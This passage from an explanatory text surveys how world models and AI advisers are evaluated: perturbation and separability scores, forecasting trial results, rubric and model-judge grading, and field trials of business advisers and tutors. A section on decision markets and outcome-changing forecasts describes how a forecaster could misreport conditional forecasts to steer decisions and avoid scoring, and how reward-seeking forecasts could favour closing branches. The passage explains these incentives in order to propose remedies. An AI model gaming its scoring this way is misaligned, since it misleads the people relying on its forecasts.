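*World Models Dream of Success* sorts outcomes into success and failure, but a planner also needs to know how far a slightly different push will move an object. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, measure this by nudging one action and leaving the later ones unchanged. Let Δ be the change this makes in the simulator's state a few steps later, and Δ̂ the change the model predicts. Their action-perturbation score is the total error in the predicted changes divided by the total size of the true ones:

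AP = Σ ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / Σ ‖Δ‖

Suppose a nudge moves a cube 10 cm further to the left. A model that predicts 10 cm scores 0, one that predicts 4 cm scores 0.6, and one that predicts no change scores 1. A model that predicts 10 cm to the right scores 2, which is worse than predicting no change. A model that always places the cube 5 cm too far forward can still score 0, because the same error appears in its predictions with and without the nudge and cancels.

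The team trained three versions of one model's dynamics predictor, each on 100,000 interactions. The first learned from an expert policy, the second from the same policy with random noise added to its actions, and the third from a uniform sweep of the workspace. They tested 34,400 nudges in each of two tasks. The table gives the results five steps after a nudge.

| Training data | Pushing a cube: state error | Pushing a cube: AP | Inserting a peg: state error | Inserting a peg: AP |
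|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.039 | 0.72 | 0.154 | 1.39 |
| Expert with noise | 0.033 | 0.62 | 0.120 | 0.75 |
| Uniform sweep | 0.135 | 2.28 | 0.218 | 1.53 |

On the peg task, the expert-trained version has a clearly lower state error than the one trained on the sweep. But both have AP scores above 1, which means they predict the effect of a nudge less accurately than assuming it has no effect. The expert's data, like the games of good Othello players, contain little about what happens after a departure from a good path.

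The score depends on how many steps ahead the evaluator measures. On the cube task, the noise-trained version does better than the expert-trained one after three to five steps but worse after one, two or ten. On the peg task, all three versions score above 1 after ten steps. Some of the measured error comes from the tool that translates the model's internal state into positions. Even the true future images score 0.37 on the cube task and 0.19 on the peg task when passed through the model's encoder and that tool.

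### Do these measures predict control?

*Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Its tasks hide something important from the camera. In one, the object to push may be behind a screen, and in another, corridors in different parts of a maze look nearly identical. A model can predict every image well in such a task and still fail to distinguish a useful move from a useless one.

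The counterfactual separability measure uses pairs of action sequences from the same starting point. In the simulator, the two sequences in a pair lead to either different outcomes or the same outcome. The score is the probability that a random different-outcome pair is further apart in the model's internal representation than a random same-outcome pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Across five standard types of world model, separability correlated with planning success at 0.94 on the pushing task and 0.95 on the maze. With only five data points, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.34 to nearly 1. In both tasks, the model with the second-highest separability had only the third-highest success rate.

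Zhou and Zhang then trained a new model to keep different outcomes apart. It succeeded on 74.6% of pushing tasks and 78.9% of mazes, compared with 65.1% and 67.3% for the best standard type of model. But it learned from the simulator's outcome labels, which the other models did not have. Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that they have not tested how much of the benefit came from the labels and how much from the training method.

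Like Fréchet video distance, separability can't detect a model that swaps the outcomes of left and right, because the swapped outcomes are just as far apart. The action-perturbation score would detect that mistake, but nobody has shown how it relates to control. Gaggar and colleagues did not test their three versions on planning, and they call the relation between action sensitivity and useful planning an open question.

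In the study by Xu and colleagues, better predictions did not produce better control. On the main simulated tasks, the robot succeeded 96.6% of the time after training on altered sequences and 96.8% after standard training. In separate kitchen tasks, the training that most widened the gap between the values of normal and altered actions cut success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. The same network predicts outcomes and controls the robot's movements, so training on failed sequences may have taught it some bad movements. Using the improved values to choose among several candidate actions brought no clear benefit either.

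None of the three studies tested whether its measure predicts success on a physical robot. For now, these measures are best at ruling models out, because a model that can't distinguish the results of two actions can't help a planner choose between them. Models that pass this check may still fail for other reasons.

### Predicting the results of trials

Outside a simulator, the best substitute for replaying a decision is a randomised trial. If a coin flip determines who gets the treatment, the two groups will be about equal in severity and everything else that affects recovery. The difference between their recovery rates then estimates the average effect, which is 15 percentage points for the hospital's patients.

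A simple trial reveals only a treatment's average effect. The results would look the same whether the treatment saved 20% of severe patients and harmed none, or saved 50% and prevented another 30% from recovering. An evaluator can therefore use trials to check a model's predictions for a group, but not its predictions for one patient or one shop owner.

An evaluator can test a model against trials by asking it to predict results that were not public when its training data ended. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues ran a large early version of this test in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects. They had GPT-4 answer the survey questions as a range of simulated participants, only some of whom had seen the experimental message.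 The difference between the two groups' answers was the predicted effect. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and at 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data.

The *Nature* version of *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 did about as well as pooled human forecasts but systematically overestimated the size of effects. Correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. In a commentary, Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology notes that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, and that averaging the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

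As with ProWorld's imagined success rates, predictions can correlate highly with real results and still be consistently wrong. Suppose three posters would raise a shop's sales by 1%, 2% and 3%, and a model predicts 2%, 4% and 6%. The correlation is perfect. But if a poster pays for itself only when sales rise by more than 3%, an owner who relies on the model will print the second and third posters and lose money on both.

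Advice also depends on whether an effect holds for people like the asker, which is harder to predict. *The AI interviewer* cites a study that used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. It also reports that the method in Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, was about 78% accurate over 276 field experiments in economics. That figure doesn't measure how well the method predicted the size of effects.

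### Current models and unpublished economics

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gives better evidence about current models. It uses economics studies, nearly all randomised, whose results first became public in 2026. The models forecast each study's effects from its registered plan, without search tools. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, answered 862 questions from 21 papers released after its knowledge cutoff at the end of April.

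Vivalt measures effects in standard deviations, so a course that raises wages by a tenth of their usual spread has an effect of 0.1. Most effects are small, so a small error doesn't by itself show that a model predicts well. The paper therefore compares the models with two very simple forecasts.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | Mean squared error without sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| Every effect is zero | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |
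| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |

The last column covers the 538 questions with a known standard error. A trial's reported effect τ̂ differs from the true effect τ because the trial has a limited number of participants. For a forecast f made before the trial,

expected (f − τ̂)² = (f − τ)² + SE²

so Vivalt subtracts the squared standard error, SE², to estimate how far the forecasts are from the truth. Taking square roots of the last column gives a typical effect of about 0.20 standard deviations and a typical error for Astra of about 0.12. The forecasts are clearly informative, but a forecast effect of 0.1 would still be compatible with an intervention that does nothing.

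The exaggeration seems to have shrunk. For the three newest models, real effects rose by 0.86 to 0.90 for each unit of predicted effect. That figure would be 0.5 if a model doubled every effect. Newer models may not be the whole reason, because the two papers used different kinds of experiment and Vivalt's models forecast effects directly instead of simulating participants. Five of the six models also estimated their uncertainty reasonably well, with 80% intervals that contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time.

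Leaks are less of a worry here than in most backtests, but they are still possible because economists present results at seminars long before they publish. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures and asked the models to report any result they recalled. They recalled results only from papers she had already excluded. Every model still beat the average of the other papers when up to about half of the papers were removed, starting with the best predicted.

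Selection is harder to deal with. Vivalt's procedure generated 14,103 questions from 39 papers, but only 1,459 matched a published result closely enough to enter the main analysis. Studies with longer plans also tended to be easier to predict. Researchers run trials of interventions that somebody already thinks are promising, while people ask chatbots about all sorts of ideas. The paper has no human forecasts of the same trials, so it doesn't show whether an expert would have done better.

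### Realistic answers, wrong effects

When no trial exists, researchers often validate a simulation by checking whether its simulated people answer like real ones. For instance, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 2.9 million responses from past experiments. On new studies, its answers were 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than the original model's.

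A model can give realistic answers and still get the effect of a change wrong. Suppose a leaflet raises average support for a policy from 60 to 62 points. A model that predicts 50 without the leaflet and 52 with it is 10 points off each time but gets the effect right. A model that predicts 62 without the leaflet and 60 with it is only 2 points off each time, but it wrongly predicts that the leaflet lowers support by 2 points.

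In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) found errors of this kind when three language models simulated each of the 59,508 participants in a climate experiment that covered 62 countries and 11 interventions. The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points out of 100, about as much as those of two simple regression models (23 to 24 points). But their estimates of the average effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions' estimates. Across countries, the correlation between the error on individual answers and the error on average effects was only 0.10.

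Li and Ji then imitated a researcher who has no trial results and picks a prompt by how well it reproduces the answers of people who received no intervention. The selected prompt showed the model examples from similar respondents. It made the estimates of the intervention's effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's estimates of environmental action, the error grew from 8 points to 44.

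All three models were small and old, and the regressions had learned from human responses, so the study is weak evidence of how well today's best models would do. It better supports the methodological point that improving a model's match to observed answers can make its answer to the doctor's question worse. Matching observed answers tests association, which is also what the 58% and 70% in the hospital's records measure.

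### Natural experiments

Many decisions are too large, too slow or too unfair for researchers to randomise, but circumstances sometimes create a natural experiment with nearly random assignment. For example, if a council has too few market stalls and allocates them by lottery, an evaluator can check predictions about the effect of a stall by comparing the shops that won one with those that applied and lost.

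Most natural experiments don't involve a lottery. Two of the 39 studies that Vivalt first collected are of this kind, one on banning phones in schools and one on stopping people from buying sugary drinks with US food assistance. Both use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that did not. If average test scores rise from 60 to 66 in schools that ban phones and from 60 to 64 elsewhere, the estimated effect is

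(66 − 60) − (64 − 60) = 2 points

The estimate is right only if both groups would have improved equally without the ban. If the schools that banned phones had also hired better teachers, and would have gained 6 points anyway, the true effect is zero. A model that correctly predicted zero would then score worse against the estimate than one that predicted 2. The evaluator can't remove this error by adding more schools.

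Natural experiments are also rare for any particular question and tend to be well known, so it is difficult to find ones whose results aren't already in a model's training data.

### Forecasts for the option nobody chose

For many decisions, there is no trial or natural experiment. An evaluator can still ask for forecasts that depend on the decision, such as the chance that profits grow if the owner opens the branch and the chance if the owner waits. In decision markets, an idea associated with the economist Robin Hanson, traders bet on the outcome under each option. The decision-maker picks the option with the better price, and the market cancels all bets on the other option.

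Cancelling bets creates a bad incentive. Suppose the true chance of growth is 60% if the owner opens the branch and 10% if the owner waits, and the owner picks the option with the higher forecast. If a forecaster reports both numbers honestly, the owner opens the branch and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.24. If the forecaster falsely reports 5% for opening and truthfully reports 10% for waiting, the owner waits. The expected score then improves to 0.09, and the false forecast is never tested. The Brier score is proper for a single question, but not when the forecasts determine which question gets answered.

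The computer scientist Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed a solution in 2011, which is to leave every option some chance of being chosen. Suppose the owner follows the better forecast 90% of the time and does the opposite 10% of the time. The evaluator divides each score by the probability of the option the owner took. An option that happens 10% of the time now counts ten times as much when it does, so the expected total is

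0.9 × (score for opening ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × (score for waiting ÷ 0.1) = score for opening + score for waiting

The probabilities cancel, and the forecaster can't gain by influencing the decision. Honest forecasts have an expected total of 0.33, compared with 0.63 for the dishonest pair.

Randomizing means the owner must sometimes take the option that looks worse. Doing this less often makes the scores more erratic, because each result from an option chosen 1% of the time is weighted a hundredfold. It would be unreasonable to decide at random whether to mortgage the house, but a chain that makes hundreds of small decisions about opening hours or window displays could randomize some of them, and so could a company whose AI adviser suggests such things to thousands of shops. Developers who train an adviser only on the results of the options people chose could create the same bad incentive without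 running a market.

Even an honest conditional forecast can mislead, because the decision may reveal something about the chance of success. Suppose the owner will commission a survey of the neighbourhood and open the branch only if the result is good, which has an even chance. The branch succeeds 70% of the time after a good survey and 30% after a bad one. The correct forecast for "if the owner opens" is 70%. But an owner who reads that forecast, skips the survey and opens has only a 50% chance of success. One remedy is to settle bets only when the decision was made by coin toss, since the toss contains no information about the neighbourhood. Most forecasts are then never scored, so the evaluator needs many more decisions to learn anything.

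### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast that leads a bank to refuse a loan can cause the failure it predicts, and scoring rules handle such forecasts badly. Suppose the bank lends only if an AI system estimates that a new branch's risk of failure is below 50%. The branch has a 20% chance of failing with the loan and a 95% chance without it. Forecasts of 20% and 95% would both be correct, because the bank would lend after the first and refuse after the second.

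Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the one that keeps the branch open. The other forecast, of 95%, has a lower, and so better, expected Brier score (0.05, against 0.16 for the forecast of 20%), because near-certain failure is easier to predict than probable success. A developer who rewarded the system only for its score would therefore reward it for closing branches.

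Warnings have the reverse problem. If a town has an 80% chance of flood damage, and people respond to an 80% forecast by building a barrier that lowers the chance to 10%, the forecast's expected Brier score is 0.58. That is far worse than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%, even though the forecast may have prevented the damage.

An evaluator can avoid both problems by sealing the forecasts until the outcomes are known. This measures how well a model predicts outcomes when nobody has seen its forecasts, but it leaves out how the advice affects its readers. To include that effect, the model has to treat publication as an action and forecast what would happen after each message it might send. The evaluator can then check those forecasts by randomising which cases the bank sees, making this a trial of the advice.

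Randomising individual cases still misses effects that appear only when many people follow the same advice. Suppose a trial tells 50 of a city's 1,000 cafés to open an hour earlier, and their takings rise by 5%. Much of that increase may come from customers who would otherwise have gone to the other 950. If all 1,000 cafés open earlier, the gain could disappear while the wage bill stays higher. To detect this, an evaluator would have to randomise whole cities, which leaves far fewer units to compare.

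## Expert and model grading of open-ended answers

Most advice is never tested in a randomised trial. When an owner asks a one-off question about one branch, nobody will randomise a hundred similar owners to check the reply. An evaluator can still read the reply and judge whether it overlooks the rent or misstates the tax rules. The evaluator can be a human expert or a model judge, which is an AI model that grades another model's output. A model judge graded the static version of InteractiveBench.

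Graders either check an answer against a rubric (a written list of criteria) or compare two answers and pick the better one. A rubric resembles Stuhlmüller's factored evaluation because it replaces "Is this good advice?" with smaller, easier questions. It also allows several good answers, since a cautious plan and a bold one can both earn the point for budgeting for stock.

### A rubric, item by item

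In August 2026, Elicit's *BioDecisionBench* applied rubrics to drug development. Elicit, which makes AI research tools, worked with pharmaceutical researchers and executives to build 40 tasks from 26 real cases in which reasoning in the life sciences had gone badly wrong. Each task has a detailed prompt and a rubric for the judges.

One case concerns what time of day cancer patients receive immunotherapy. A 2021 study of past records found that patients treated earlier in the day lived longer. Similar studies followed, and researchers planned at least 13 randomised trials. The first published trial reported a benefit but was later retracted.

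In the task, someone working on a kidney-cancer treatment asks whether to change appointment times or fund another trial. The full rubric has 31 items. The table shows how two invented memos score on the seven items that Elicit gives as examples.

| Item | The memo earns the point if it | Memo P | Memo Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | notes that moving the cut-off for "early" changed the result | yes | yes |
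| A10 | notes that in one trial, patients who lived closer to the hospital tended to get earlier treatment | no | yes |
| A11 | notes that the result is sensitive to small changes in the analysis, such as the exact cut-off | yes | yes |
| B2 | notes the reliance on scheduled times instead of actual treatment times | no | yes |
| B3 | notes that time zones and time recording were inconsistent | no | yes |
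| D1 | sets a minimum effect that would be worthwhile | yes | yes |
| D2 | does not recommend switching to early treatment | yes | no |

A10 is the same kind of problem as the one in the hospital records, where doctors mostly treated the sickest patients. Living near the hospital makes it easier to get early appointments, but also care in general. A3 and A11 give credit for almost the same observation. Elicit's own agent got credit for A11 by pointing out that the effect disappeared when "early" meant before 3:18 pm instead of 3:48 pm.

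If the seven items count equally, P scores 57% and Q scores 86%, even though Q recommends the switch and the problems it lists are reasons not to make it. Some rubrics avoid this by weighting the criteria and subtracting points for dangerous advice. A five-point penalty for recommending the switch would leave Q with 1 point out of 7.

Reading the reasoning also lets a grader catch mistakes without waiting for an outcome. The analysis plan in Elicit's prompt includes only patients who had at least four infusions, but it counts survival from the first infusion. It therefore excludes patients who died before their fourth, which can distort the comparison between early and late treatment. *PRBench* (2025), which uses rubrics with more than 19,000 criteria in total to grade about 1,100 tasks in finance and law, found that models often reached conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning.

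### A company tests its own product

Elicit's research agent scored highest on BioDecisionBench, at 76.6%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came next, at between 66% and 69%, and three specialised science tools scored between 45% and 49%. Three model judges from different developers graded every answer, and Elicit averaged their marks. When Elicit compared answers to the same task, its agent scored higher than Opus 5 in 70.6% of comparisons and lower in 15.6%.

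Elicit wrote the test and also built the agent being tested. The agent drafts an answer, a second model criticises the draft using guidance on common types of reasoning error, and the agent revises it. Elicit says that without this step its agent did no better than the other systems. It also believes that the same types of error are behind many failures in drug development, so the same ideas probably shaped both the guidance and the rubrics.

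The gain may still be real, because a good checklist can improve an answer. The evaluation lacks a comparison in which Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol get the same guidance. Outsiders could run that comparison if Elicit publishes the benchmark, as it plans to.

Elicit goes further, suggesting that its agent's answer could have saved two people who died of liver failure after taking a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. A rubric score can't support that claim because it can show only that the answer contained warnings experts consider important, not whether researchers would have acted on them or found a safer treatment if they had.

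### Graders who know how it ended

A good decision can turn out badly. If a branch has an 80% chance of succeeding and the owner can easily afford the loss, opening it may be sensible even though one in five such branches will fail. Someone who grades the decision after the failure should ignore the result, but people find this hard.

The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated the problem in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In five studies, they gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, including everything the decision-maker knew and the outcome. In one case, a man with heart pain has an operation that kills 8% of patients. Students rated the thinking behind a decision more highly when the outcome was good, although those who were asked said outcomes shouldn't count.

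The same bias could affect anyone who writes a rubric about a famous failure. US regulators approved the muscular dystrophy therapy in 2023 based on a biomarker, for a disease with no effective treatment. Some approvals of that kind will fail even if each is a reasonable gamble. After the deaths, it seems that any competent adviser would have put a warning about the liver first.

An evaluator can reduce the bias by writing the criteria only from documents available at the time and using graders who don't know the outcome. Both steps are hard when the case is well known. The tested models' training data may also include the outcome, as in a leaky backtest.

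Testing only on decisions that failed creates a separate problem, because an adviser who rejects every proposal would look perfect. A robot model that always predicts failure looks perfect in the same way when it is tested only on failing movements. Most of Elicit's sample items require specific reasons, so rejection alone would score poorly, but an agent that finds fault with everything could still look better than it is. Including decisions that looked just as doubtful beforehand but succeeded would correct for this.

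### How far experts agree

OpenAI's HealthBench, a large set of rubrics for health questions, provides unusually good data on agreement among experts. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, each pairing an answer with a criterion, and most cases had two graders. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met overall, and two people marking 77% as met at random would disagree 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23), so the physicians disagreed less than chance would predict, but not enormously less.

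The identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, so differences in strictness between graders were not the main cause of disagreement. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high for questions that lacked context or were ambiguous as for questions without uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. An evaluator can therefore improve agreement somewhat by supplying missing facts, although missing context and ambiguity explain only about 3% of the variation.

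Borgohain and Mariathas also assign 81.8% of the variation to individual cases and treat it as noise in the physicians' judgments. This overstates the noise because their model has no separate term for the quality of each answer, so even an answer that every physician correctly fails adds to the 81.8%.

Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) introduced a harder successor, HealthBench Professional, which uses 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries. In about a third of the examples, physicians were deliberately trying to make a model fail. For comparison, physicians in the relevant specialty wrote answers with unlimited time and access to the web. In May 2026, Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* listed these scores:

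| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| MDIA, the top system | 62.7 |

The AI systems' answers satisfied more of the physicians' criteria, but these results don't show that patients would do better by following them. GPT-5.4 was also the judge, so it graded its own answers against the physicians' answers. A slight bias toward its own style could account for its 4.4-point lead.

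### Choosing between two answers

Sometimes graders can recognise a better answer without being able to list in advance what makes it better. They can then state a pairwise preference, which means choosing one of two answers. The Bradley–Terry model turns many such choices into a rating. It gives each system i a strength pᵢ, so that

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A system with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. The rating measures only relative quality, so a terrible business plan wins when compared with a worse one.

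Inbasekar and colleagues collected 2,696 such choices from seven people who compared videos by six models. On average, two people agreed 66.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Even so, the six models fell into three clearly separate tiers. A model judge that graded the same videos produced the same tiers.

Judges agree much more easily about models than about single videos, because random errors cancel over many comparisons. A judge that picks the better model's video only 60% of the time will pick that model in a majority of 50 independent comparisons about 90% of the time. Such a judge is useful for choosing a model but is little help in deciding whether to trust one answer.

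### How model judges compare with experts

Researchers often measure a judge's agreement with experts by macro-F1, because simple agreement can be misleading. For criteria marked as met, the F1 score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP counts the criteria that both the judge and the expert marked as met. FP counts those that only the judge marked as met, and FN counts those that only the expert did. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria. If experts mark 77% of criteria as met, a judge that marks everything as met agrees with them 77% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only about 0.43.

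On the original HealthBench, GPT-4.1 as a judge had a macro-F1 of 0.709, agreeing with physicians roughly as well as physicians agreed with each other. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) tested other judges on part of the same data and reported scores of 0.667 to 0.674, compared with 0.728 between physicians. On Chinese medical questions, the judge in *ClinConsensus* (2026) scored higher, at 0.81 to 0.84.

Agreement can also depend on which model wrote the answer. *ClinConsensus* had two groups of physicians mark the same answers. Their agreement was below 0.6 in 28.6% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6, but in only 5% to 7% for the three models they agreed about most. A single margin of error for the whole benchmark would not show this difference.

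Unlike random errors, biases don't cancel. One known bias favours long answers, and *InclusionMed* (2026) reports length-adjusted HealthBench Professional scores. The standard adjustment subtracts about 1.5 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. On Wizwand's list, one version of MDIA scored 62.7 with answers averaging 2,789 characters, and another scored 61.7 with answers averaging 4,383. If those scores include the usual penalty, the version with longer answers would have led by almost 4 points without it.

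Some of the advantage of long answers is legitimate, because they can cover more. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists a best score of 98.9% for accuracy on the MLCR-AA test, but only 64.8% for completeness, so omissions are evidently a bigger problem than errors on that test. But an answer with 60 warnings will match more rubric items than one with only the six that matter, and a shop owner may be worse off reading the longer answer.

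A judge may also favour its own or its developer's models, a bias called self-preference. When the main judge and a tested model come from the same developer, *JHealthBench-L* also reports that model's rank under a second judge. Elicit averages the scores of three judges, which offers less protection because one of them, Claude Opus 5, was also tested. Any self-preference there would probably help Elicit's competitors, unless Elicit's agent runs on the same models.

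### Decisions on which experts differ

Experts can make mistakes even when a question has a right answer. In ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, Florian Brand, a research engineer at Prime Intellect, describes how test designers moved from undergraduates to PhD students to leading specialists. He has repeatedly seen the AI answer correctly when the expert who wrote the question was wrong. Someone can recheck a mathematical answer, but there is no comparable check for a decision about war or a treaty.

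The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, built a simulation in which models run the United States through a series of crises. When China blockaded Taiwan, one Chinese model predicted an invasion but did little in response, while Claude acted to keep Taiwan independent. Brand points out that such a test measures both a model's reasoning and the values it acquired in training. He suggests removing the names of countries and leaders to see whether the decisions change. This is a sensible consistency test, but removing names also removes information about geography, alliances and military strength, which the evaluator has to add back to the description.

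Graders can spot some failures of reasoning regardless of their values. John Chen, a University of Arizona professor who has language models play the strategy game Civilization V, found that they rarely considered how a third civilization might exploit a war between two others. A grader can mark that as an omission without deciding whether the war was worth fighting. Similarly, two graders who disagree about whether a shop should open a second branch can agree that the advice should have considered what a rival shop would do.

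### Grading generated worlds

Graders of generated video also work without a single correct answer. *WorldModelBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses a ten-point rubric to grade videos of 350 situations in areas such as driving and robotics. A video can earn up to 3 points for carrying out the instruction, 5 for obeying physics and 2 for visual quality. Each physics point covers one type of violation, such as objects floating or passing through each other.

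Sixty-five people gave about 67,000 ratings to videos from 14 models. When several people rated the same video, their total scores ranked it the same way against another model's video 70% of the time. The best model, Kling 1.5, averaged 8.82 points but fully followed the instruction in only 61% of its videos.

The rubric can give a high score to a video in which nothing happens. A sharp, motionless image breaks none of the physical laws on the list and doesn't flicker. Read literally, the rubric would give it 7 points, more than the average for six of the 14 models. Newer models also earn nearly all the physics points. In the *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026), Wan 2.6 leads with 9.27 points, and Kling 2.6 has a perfect physics score but only 1.59 of the 3 points for following instructions.

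A deeper problem is that the prompt already states what should happen. If it says that a robot arm lifts a cup, a video of a successful lift gets full marks for following the instruction. But if the arm's grip is too weak to hold a real cup, the video is a wrong prediction. Xu and colleagues found this kind of error in a robot world model, and it would score well under this rubric.

Li and colleagues also trained a small model judge on the human ratings. Its ranking of the 14 models matched the human ranking except for two swapped pairs of adjacent models, although most of the videos in that comparison were also in its training data. It was wrong about a quarter of the time on individual ratings of videos it had not seen. It also scored 13 of the 14 models higher than people did.

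Yes-or-no questions can make judges even more lenient. Inbasekar and colleagues warn of a yes-bias, in which a judge marks the physics as correct unless the failure is catastrophic. Suppose a judge answers "yes" for 95% of correct videos and 80% of flawed ones. A model that gets 90% of its videos right then scores 93.5%, and one that gets half right scores 87.5%, so a gap of 40 points shrinks to 6. Inbasekar and colleagues instead use a 1-to-5 scale and write ten questions for each prompt and aspect of quality.

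Another approach is to gather evidence before reaching a verdict. *HarnessEval-W* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent to split the question about a video into smaller ones and assign each to another agent with suitable tools. If a ball rolls behind a box, for example, one agent might track its path while another checks whether it comes out the same size. The first agent then checks their evidence and gives a verdict. The team tested 18 world models on 330 cases and reports that the verdicts closely match human preferences. People can inspect the evidence to find where a verdict went wrong.

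It is less clear that collecting evidence makes verdicts more accurate. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared five judges of this general kind on three benchmarks and found uneven gains.

Judging is easier with a recording of what really happened. In *WorldOracle* (2026), 119 people compared pairs of predicted videos alongside the real result. Automatic scores matched their preferences 88% to 93% of the time. In the two studies without recordings, people agreed with each other only 67% to 70% of the time. These figures measure slightly different things, but the people in *WorldOracle* did have a simpler question to answer. They could see in the recording whether the cup had slipped, instead of having to decide whether a lift looked plausible.

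## Field trials and single long tasks

Expert graders can agree that an adviser's answers are good without knowing whether the people who get them end up better off. Researchers can find out with a randomised field trial. They recruit people or organisations, offer some the AI by lottery, let everyone carry on with their own work, and later measure something the participants care about, such as profits or exam results. Participants in a field trial face real consequences, unlike those in the medical-advice experiment, who only imagined being ill.

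Without a lottery, comparing users with non-users can mislead, as the hospital's records did. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a maths practice site with an AI tutor that an Arizona school district offered to 6,000 pupils. Those who solved more than 50 problems over the year scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in maths than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. But keen pupils may have practised more, so the site may not explain their higher scores.

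### Business advice in Kenya

The trial closest to the shop owner's question ran in Kenya from May to November 2023. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 small business owners. Half got an adviser built on GPT-4 that they could message on WhatsApp, and the other half got a standard business guide. The businesses included food businesses, farms and car washes, and 80% of the owners had never used a generative AI tool, according to the researchers' own account in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. The researchers measured revenue and profit.

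On average, the adviser made no detectable difference, but owners whose businesses were already doing well gained just over 15%, while owners of weaker businesses did about 8% worse. If the two groups were equal in size, the average would be a gain of about 3.5%, which a trial like this could easily miss.

Otis and colleagues looked for the cause in the conversations. Strong and weak owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they followed different suggestions and carried them out differently. Suppose the adviser suggests five ways to raise profits, and only one suits the business. An owner with good judgement may pick that one, while another may cut prices because that is easiest. A grader with a rubric would give the advice the same mark in both cases.

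The explanation is less certain than the profit figures, because nobody randomly assigned owners to choose well or badly. But a later trial of an AI assistant for teachers found a similar pattern. Students whose teachers had the assistant felt less motivated, and FutureEd reports that the damage was greatest among students of already weaker teachers. Those students also scored lower on their final exams.

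The published version of the Kenyan paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, is still based on the 2023 adviser, which used GPT-4. That model is now more than three years old, and a current one might steer weaker owners towards suggestions they can use.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors in ordinary classes, with very different results.

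Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 students in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone. Within each school and year group, a lottery assigned half of the classrooms to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which mostly asks students leading questions. Teachers in both groups had the same one-day training. For eight weeks, the Gemini classrooms were supposed to use it in two of their four weekly maths lessons. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, and the class then discussed it. An outside company wrote and ran the tests. The Gemini classrooms gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile.

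The Gemini classrooms also had tablets or computers and a new way of organising lessons, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the AI. Google and Fab AI acknowledge this and describe the teachers' role as equally essential.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) ran a trial over two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. In each school, they randomly chose one or two year groups to use the practice site Khan Academy, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, in daily remedial maths sessions. The other year groups had their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other practice software. The students assigned to Khan Academy gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more per school year.

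Khan Academy may well have produced that gain without the AI. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.0072 standard deviations per hour of practice. An earlier study of the site without Khanmigo found a gain of 0.0047 on average and 0.0086 in the classrooms that practised most efficiently. Records of the students' messages also suggest that the gain may not have come from the AI. Nearly all students tried Khanmigo, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the tutor is ready for keen students but most students don't use it that way.

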